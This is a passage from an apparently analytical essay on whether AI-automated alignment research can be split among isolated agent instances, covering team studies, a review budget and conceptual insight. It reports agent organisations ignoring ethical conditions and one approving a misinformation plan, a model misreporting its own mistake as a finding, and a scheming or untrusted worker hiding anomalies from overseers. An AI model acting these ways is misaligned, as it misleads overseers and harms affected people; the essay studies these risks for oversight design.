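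Parallel work on connected parts can be worse still. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two coding agents one feature each and compared them with a single agent that had to write both. The pair did worse with every model tested. Adding more agents lowered the success rate further, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent failed independently at the same rate, the 68.6% would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The additional loss probably comes from the agents' work not fitting together.

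### When extra agents are worth paying for

Some splits improve results if the lab spends more. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent divided programming projects among workers that saw only their own subtasks. In the main test, the agents had to recreate a program using only its documentation and a copy they could run, without seeing its code. Teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The comparison doesn't show what a single agent could have done with the same budget as a team.

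Workers helped most by exploring the program's behaviour before anyone wrote code. Each could investigate a different part and report back, and the lead then wrote the program alone. This scored as well as using workers at every stage, at half the cost. Cheap models explored well enough to give 47.5% of the improvement from a team of only strong models, for 13.9% of the added cost. When the cheap models wrote code instead, the result was worse than what the strong model produced alone. Beyond four workers, extra programmers mostly gave the lead more files to fit together, and extra testers found little new.

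On a second benchmark, writing code was the best stage to divide. The agents had received the project's file layout and an outline of each function, which already settled how the parts would connect. A research lab could similarly fix the data formats and function names before it assigns any pieces.

Searching for a method differs because one worker's discovery can help all the others. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated agents with teams of ten that shared a forum. It ran up to 100 agents on 12 tasks that a program can score, including formal proofs and faster chip code. With 100 agents in total, the teams' best result beat the isolated agents' best on 10 of the 12 tasks and was 27% higher on average.

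Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the best of 150 scores, except that here the spread comes from real differences in the attempts' quality, not from measurement noise. On average, the best of 10 attempts is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.51 above it. On one task, isolated agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Grouping the agents into teams of ten leaves a tenth as many attempts to choose from, but the teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The teams' measured advantage on this task was 17%, somewhat more than the 13% this arithmetic predicts.

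One large team was not the answer either. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents on a shared forum tend to copy the current leader. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Several separate teams limit this copying, and they also give a lab some independent results to compare. (The method needs a reliable way to pick the best team, which fuzzy research lacks.)

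Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work to workers who never heard from each other. A control-minded lab would use a similar arrangement. These teams did worse than both forum teams and isolated agents on all three reported tasks. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while forum teams averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager, and findings spread only through it.

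This seems to conflict with the financial tasks, where teams with a coordinator did best. The results probably differ because financial research consists of separate questions whose answers someone can collect at the end, while a search for better code depends on everyone learning from the latest attempt. In the running example, the literature survey resembles the financial tasks and should split well. Inventing M resembles the search for better code, so isolating the workers would probably make them much less productive.

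The closest test on research itself gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a small language model's training code. A single agent soon stopped making progress. Three workers made faster early progress by trying separate changes in isolation, while a coordinator tried to merge the changes that worked. Three specialists who edited the same code in turn produced more crashes, though Shen, Yi and colleagues consider them better suited to deep changes when there is more time. Some of the isolated workers' advantage came from extra computing, because the comparison counted rounds of research and they could train up to four candidates per round while the single agent trained one.

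### Instructions that don't reach the workers

A team can also do better on its assigned goal while ignoring a condition that a single agent would have respected. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic gave business problems to single agents and to organisations of agents with different roles. Ten tasks required consulting proposals, such as a plan to increase a bank's lending profits. Two required software. One of these programs had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection where false stories attracted more views than true ones.

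With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published guidelines less closely. On the consulting tasks, the organisations' average ethics score was 0.48 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organisations also found them less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

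The transcripts suggest two causes. One is that managers split the problem into narrow subtasks, and workers tended to drop any condition their subtask didn't state. An agent that only made financial projections rarely considered whether the plan was lawful or harmful. The other is that when agents with broader roles raised concerns, the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped including them. Reviewers were not much help. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation despite having written a more balanced method itself.

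The difference between teams and single agents depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a medical software task, but stayed the same for news recommendations. The OpenAI models that Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested mostly showed no difference, partly because one of them had low scores even when it worked alone. So not every team shows the difference, and training can reduce it, but a lab can't infer how a team will behave from testing its members individually.

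Research projects also have conditions of this kind. If the lab tells one worker to reduce deception and another to measure capability, the first may complete its task by producing a model that refuses half of all questions. Any condition on the whole project should therefore appear in the instructions for every piece it could affect, and someone should test the combined result against it again. This makes the instructions longer and can reveal the larger aim, which the lab may want to hide.

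### A budget for 100 pieces

Splitting a project also takes people's time, and a rough budget shows how much this matters. Suppose a project has 100 pieces, and three separate agent instances do each piece, taking two hours each. A person spends 15 minutes checking each piece. The instances disagree on 10 pieces, and each disagreement takes a person two hours to resolve. An agent-hour costs $22, as in Wen and colleagues' study, and a human hour costs $150, which is what Chen and colleagues paid their researchers.

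| Item | Calculation | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' work | 100 × 2 × 3 | 600 agent-hours | $13,200 |
| Checking | 100 × 0.25 | 25 human hours | $3,750 |
| Resolving disagreements | 10 × 2 | 20 human hours | $3,000 |
| Total | | 600 agent-hours and 45 human hours | $19,950 |

Doing each piece once without checks would cost $4,400, so repetition and checking make the project about four and a half times as expensive. Agents account for two thirds of the total. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimate for model fees alone, agents would cost $2,400, and people would account for almost three quarters of the total.

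Human time limits the speed, whatever the prices. If the pieces don't depend on each other, 300 agents could finish all the runs in two hours, but one person would still need 45 hours to deal with the results. Suppose a lab has five reviewers who can each spend 30 hours a week on this. At 27 minutes per piece, they can handle about 333 pieces a week. Those pieces require 2,000 agent-hours, which 12 agents running around the clock can supply, so adding more agents would only lengthen the review queue.

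The budget leaves out the work of writing the pieces. If a person needs half an hour for each, that adds 50 hours and brings the total to 95, or 57 minutes per piece. Delegating this way is then still worthwhile for a task that would take a researcher a full day, but not for one that would take under an hour, unless many pieces can use the same template. The total also assumes that every piece eventually passes, and it excludes time for judging whether the tests measure the right thing and for combining the results.

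If the lab runs the third instance only when the first two disagree, and they disagree on 10 pieces, it needs 420 agent-hours instead of 600 and saves $3,960, but the reviewers still work 45 hours. Scripts can reduce those hours. If they can fully check 60 of the 100 pieces, the reviewers spend 10 hours checking instead of 25. Clearer instructions also help, since each disagreement they prevent saves the reviewers as much time as it takes to check eight pieces.

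Finer splitting can easily increase the total time. If the lab cuts the same work into 200 pieces of one hour each, the agents work the same number of hours. But if each piece still takes 15 minutes to check, because the reviewer has to understand what it is for, checking takes 50 hours instead of 25. The finer split saves time only if it brings the check below seven and a half minutes per piece, or prevents enough disagreements to offset the extra checking time.

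## Whether new concepts can come out of split research

The comparisons of teams with single agents measured lost work on tasks that already had a score. Splitting a project might also make it miss ideas that would change what it should be scoring, and those comparisons wouldn't detect this.

### What counts as a conceptual insight

A conceptual insight is a new way to frame a problem, a new quantity to measure, or a reason to drop an assumption. A recent example of a new framing in alignment research comes from MASK, a public benchmark for deception. It separates honesty from knowledge by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, whether or not that belief is correct. Performance gap recovered is a new quantity that turned a vague worry about people supervising AIs smarter than themselves into a number that an experiment can raise or lower.

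Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a dropped assumption from physics. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light waves needed a medium to travel through, the aether, although they had no evidence for it. They dropped the assumption only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

This is different from what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, because many insights, including relativity, become fairly easy to check once somebody has had them.

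### Why it is hard to split

A piece needs a stated output and a test for accepting it, and nobody can write either without a framing of the problem. The pieces in the running example assume that a test can provoke deception and that M either reduces it or doesn't. If someone added a piece that asked for a better definition of deception, a reviewer would already need most of that definition to score the answers.

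Insights also tend to turn up while people are looking for something else. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes, and wanted to see why the gap between two successive cubes is never itself a cube. So he wrote out the gaps, then the gaps between those, and so on:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

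7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He didn't find a proof, but he noticed that the cubes always end in a row of 6s, and that for nth powers the last row is always n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 24 for fourth powers). He says he has partly reconstructed this account after half a century. Still, a worker assigned to "look for a cube among the gaps" would have reported that there were none, passed its test, and left the pattern unreported in its rough work.

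Splitting the research can also spread the evidence for an explanation across several workers. Suppose M teaches X to contradict people rather than to be honest. The worker that trains X sees it correct a user who was right, and treats this as minor. The evaluator records a 10-point drop in following instructions, which the capability check allows. An auditor finds that X has become stubborn in long conversations. Each report can be accurate, but only someone who reads all three together will realize that X has learned to contradict people.

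### Models that have the whole task

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent research paradigms as well as metrics. They count measuring what you care about among the most important hard-to-supervise tasks, and inventing a metric is a large part of that task. They also worry that agents may come to rely on concepts so unfamiliar that people can't evaluate the arguments built on them.

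A shortage of ideas currently seems to be the more common problem. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan that has a model choose between framings.

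*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same tests, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

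Epoch has also tested invention directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents try to match the gains from a training technique that people had published but the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is an early result with a single technique, but the test is well designed to measure invention, because any idea that worked as well would have counted.

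The largest trial so far had a similar outcome, with agents that were reliable checkers when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint about the trial, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and reviewed one another's studies. People chose the topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

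None of these studies compares split research with unsplit research. The agents in Epoch's tests could see the whole task and still mostly recombined what they knew. If that is typical of current models, a lab that isolates its workers today may lose few insights, because the workers would have had few anyway. The loss would grow as models get better at having ideas.

### Small teams and remote teams

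Studies of human scientists do compare ways of organising research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each one displaced the work it built on. For a paper, the measure is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the older work, D is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. A high score means that later researchers no longer felt they needed the older work.

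Small teams tended to produce disruptive work and large teams to develop existing ideas. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this. The same pattern appeared when individuals moved between small and large teams, so original people preferring small teams can't be the whole explanation.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, studied the effect of distance between teammates using 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. Teams spread across cities were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place, and this held across fields, periods and team sizes. Remote colleagues mostly worked together on late-stage technical tasks, and were less likely to conceive ideas or design the research together.

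The comparison between these teams and a hundred isolated agents is loose, so it doesn't show that the agents will have no new ideas. D measures citations rather than insight, and it can be wrong. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, b and c are both 0 and the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Both studies are also observational, so teams may have chosen their size or location to suit the kind of work they planned.

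Lin, Frey and Wu think remote teams are worse at combining what their members know, especially knowledge that is hard to write down. Unlike remote colleagues, copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so they have less to combine. But each copy learns something different from its own experiments, and isolation prevents the copies from sharing what they learn. Isolation also limits communication more than distance does, since remote colleagues can still call each other.

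The findings on remote work suggest that distance hinders technical work less than it hinders coming up with ideas. A lab could therefore have a few people who talk to each other frame the research, and distribute the experiments. Many instances carrying out a small group's ideas might then behave more like a small team than a large one, though neither study tested this.

### Agents against 28 researchers

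The best evidence that automated research can compete with people's ideas comes from Chen and colleagues. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures in the study. A researcher had up to eight hours to propose a training method for a failure of their choice. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained the model with three random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

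The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this apparent defeat as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise anything after seeing a result. The scoring makes a single attempt very risky, because a method that fails to improve even one benchmark gets zero overall. One researcher noted in their proposal that too small an update would score the same as a broken one. An agent that made this mistake could raise the learning rate and try again.

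The number of attempts also matters. Humans proposed about four ideas per failure, compared with roughly 150 methods from the agents. If both came from the same normal distribution, the best of four would on average be about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 150 about 2.65. The agents' best idea would therefore be expected to beat the best human one by a wide margin, even if their typical idea were no better.

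The best human idea and the best agent idea on deception were much the same. Both train the model to answer the same way with and without pressure, as M does in the running example. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether the statement they contained was true, so that the model couldn't learn to contradict everything. The refinement is clever, but both proposals cite earlier papers for the central idea.

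In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs did about equally well, so one more idea, from a researcher who had spent at most a day on it, made no measurable difference. The experiment didn't test whether human ideas in general help agents, because the agents in every run began by reading the same literature, which is full of human ideas.

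Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the added variety didn't last. Chen and colleagues sorted methods against jailbreaks into eight families and measured variety in bits, where 0 means that every method is in one family and 3 means that all eight are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all the teams were near 0.4. These agents could read one another's results. Splitting the work so that they couldn't would probably preserve the variety for longer, so isolation isn't always bad for new ideas.

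Neither experiment could have detected a conceptual insight. People had defined the failures, chosen the benchmarks and set the scoring metric before anyone proposed a method. If a researcher or an agent had realised that the deception benchmarks measured the wrong thing, they would have had no way to submit that finding.

### Asking for novelty

If agents settle on familiar ideas, a lab can reject those ideas. Chen and colleagues tried this on sycophancy and power seeking. Their judge model searched the web and approved only methods it rated above 60 out of 100 for surprise. On their scale, 41 to 60 means a sensible but non-obvious adaptation, and anything above 80 means a new mechanism.

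| Novelty score | Human ideas | Best agent method, no filter | Best agent method, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

The filter did not hurt benchmark scores, and it improved them on sycophancy. But that improvement didn't carry over to the Petri audits, where the novel sycophancy method was hardly better than no training.

The rise in novelty is less impressive than it looks. The model that ran the filter was also on the panel that produced these scores, so methods that got through were bound to score fairly high. All the judges were Claude models, like the agents. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from the Allen Institute for AI, found that small changes to the setup of such an evaluation can produce very different verdicts. Both filtered methods also scored well below 80. The filter seems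 to have pushed agents towards unusual combinations of known techniques, which is useful but far from a new framing.

### Directions that researchers would have dropped

Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One of the more elaborate methods recovered 0.93 of the performance gap. It searches the strong model's internals, without using labels, for a signal that behaves like truth, and trains mostly on examples where that signal agrees with the weak teacher. It then makes small random changes to the model and favours those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two chat replies swap places.

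The agents again recombined components from earlier research. But their results gave researchers who expected a direction to fail a reason to drop that assumption. In that limited sense, the agents produced conceptual insights by trying things that people wouldn't have bothered to try.

Wen and colleagues suggest that research taste may matter less than people think. If taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, a lab may be able to replace it by trying a wide variety of directions and keeping what works. This is plausible when an attempt takes a couple of hours and returns a score, but much less plausible for choosing a definition of deception, because there is no score for how well a definition worked.

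The evidence also comes from agents that had a good deal of freedom. Each ran a whole cycle of research, from idea to result, and shared its findings with the others. A worker given only the training piece of the running example would have had no chance to make the same discoveries.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, a theory paper that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, before AI systems did research, shows a different way to split a conceptual problem. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as "the 10^100th digit of π is 7". The answer is already fixed, and ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes, so the theory cannot represent the considerable doubt that any real reasoner has about the digit.

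As another researcher in the field recalls, Garrabrant first wrote down a number of smaller properties that a solution ought to have. He invented systems that had one property each, then systems that had several, and finally found one that had them all. Two of the properties were roughly these:

- *Learning patterns.* If a tenth of the digits in some sequence are 7s, and there is no quick way to predict which, the probability of a 7 should settle at 10%.
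- *Respecting logic.* If two statements can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone knows which is false.

The final theory treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Its only requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

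Both properties follow from this requirement. Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.20. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects 0.20 per share and pays out 0.10 on average, so the trader's profits grow without limit. Or suppose the market keeps pricing pairs of incompatible statements at 0.60 each. A trader who sells both collects 1.20 and pays out at most 1. A market that meets the requirement must eventually correct both mistakes. But the theory has no separate components for patterns and logic, and it doesn't contain the earlier systems.

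So splitting the problem into requirements helped, even though the solution didn't split the same way. Requirements also make good subtasks. A task like "Find any method that has this property, and prove that it does" has a clear acceptance test, which a proof assistant could possibly run. A lab could give each requirement to a separate instance without telling it about the others.

The last step is the difficult one, because nobody could have reached the final theory by joining the partial solutions. Somebody who understood them had to replace them all with a new idea. Choosing the requirements also took judgement, since a badly chosen one can rule out the right answer. The example is a single success, remembered afterwards, in which the same person worked on the parts and the whole. It is a reason to think that partial solutions can lead to a concept, but it isn't evidence that workers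 who never see each other's solutions would find it.

### Is a correct result enough?

Perhaps a lab doesn't need new concepts if it can get correct results without them. Mathematicians have been arguing about this since AI systems began to solve their famous problems. In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. The signatories fear that AI will produce a great many true-or-false answers without that process and damage the field.

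Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes an argument for the opposite view. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the real value of mathematics, but says that mathematicians have always been selective about what they understand. They routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, mathematicians who build on a machine-made proof that a computer has checked are only extending an existing practice.

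Nguyen's argument works for alignment research where such proofs exist. A lab can rely on a verified theorem about a training script without knowing why it is true, because the proof covers every case the theorem describes. A score covers only the cases that somebody tested, so if nobody knows why M reduces deception, nobody can say whether it will still do so in a larger model or a new situation.

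When Wen and colleagues tried the method on a production model and it failed, they could trace the failure to the model's weak preferences because they understood how the method worked. Without that understanding, they would have known only that it failed. They warn that science would become "merely hill-climbing" if agents produced ideas that people couldn't follow, and they suggest also training agents to be legible.

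A lab probably doesn't need to understand a failure that is common, easy to measure and not too harmful, since it can test each new model for it. That approach doesn't work for rare and serious failures. Chen and colleagues note that their agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark, and a new kind of failure won't have one until somebody has thought of it.

In the second reply, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than output, but points out that universities have rewarded output for decades and can hardly complain when machines produce it. A lab that judges its research by the number of accepted pieces would be making the same mistake.

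### Dividing the labour

Chen and colleagues read their comparison of agents with human researchers as evidence for a division of labour. People frame the problem by choosing or building the benchmarks, agents find promising methods in numbers that people can't match, and people refine those methods. Similarly, Carlsmith would use the time that automation saves to have agents do a great deal of empirical work on evaluating research, so that people are better prepared to automate the conceptual part later.

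The weakness of this arrangement is that the people who frame the problem no longer run the experiments, so they won't see an odd result that might have changed their minds unless a worker reports it. Workers on every piece should therefore report anomalies as well as the main output. In the running example, the instructions for the training piece could include this line: "List anything you did not expect, and say where in the logs it appears. You do not need to explain it."

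Workers should report their observations separately from their explanations. GPT-6 Astra correctly observed that 22% of runs returned no answer, but its explanation was wrong. A person who read the observation might have thought of the token budget within a minute. An observation with a pointer to the logs is also easy to check, so it doesn't matter much whether the worker is trustworthy.

Models can now find many discrepancies in published research and extend it within its existing goals and assumptions. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a model on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%) and developed new extensions for 923, all in line with the original article's goals and assumptions. A reader who wants to know whether those goals or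 assumptions were mistaken still has to look at the flagged discrepancies.

With so many flags, somebody has to sort them. Suppose each of the 300 runs in the 100-piece budget reports two surprises, and a model groups the duplicates until 200 are left. At three minutes each, a person needs 10 hours to read them, on top of the 45 hours for checking and resolving disagreements. That is affordable if even one of them shows that the project is asking the wrong question. (A surprise that all three instances of a piece report is more likely to be real than one that only a single instance reports, but the single report may be the more interesting one.)

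An untrusted worker can also omit an anomaly or hide it among many trivial ones. The lab can partly guard against this by keeping complete logs outside the worker's control and having a different model search them. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every failed attempt and dead end by default, whereas human researchers usually publish only what worked. Those records are probably the best material available for someone looking for a new idea.

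All of this needs a reader who sees the whole project, and preferably more than one. They should read the reports from different pieces side by side, as in the example where M teaches X to contradict people, and can turn what they find into new pieces. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would take a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure and build a test that reliably provokes it, which would make it faster to turn an anomaly into a benchmark.

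A lab could also let an untrusted model read everything and suggest framings. That gives up the advantage of hiding the larger aim, and the model may withhold its best idea. But a suggestion does little harm if people accept it only after confirming a prediction that follows from it and could have failed. For example, the best human proposal against deception treats Gemma-2-2B's lies as a reaction to pressure, not a lack of knowledge. If that's right, copying the model's internal state from a plain question into a pressured one should help it resist the pressure. The proposal cites an experiment in which doing this raised the model's resistance from 49% to 86%. The experiment would have been just as informative if a scheming model had suggested the framing.

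A lab could measure whether a reader of split reports would notice an insight. It could use recently finished projects, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for testing agents, and choose ones in which somebody changed the question halfway through. One group would get the complete logs up to that point, and another would get only the outputs and anomaly reports that separate pieces would have produced. If the second group proposes the change much less often, the reports leave out something the framers need.
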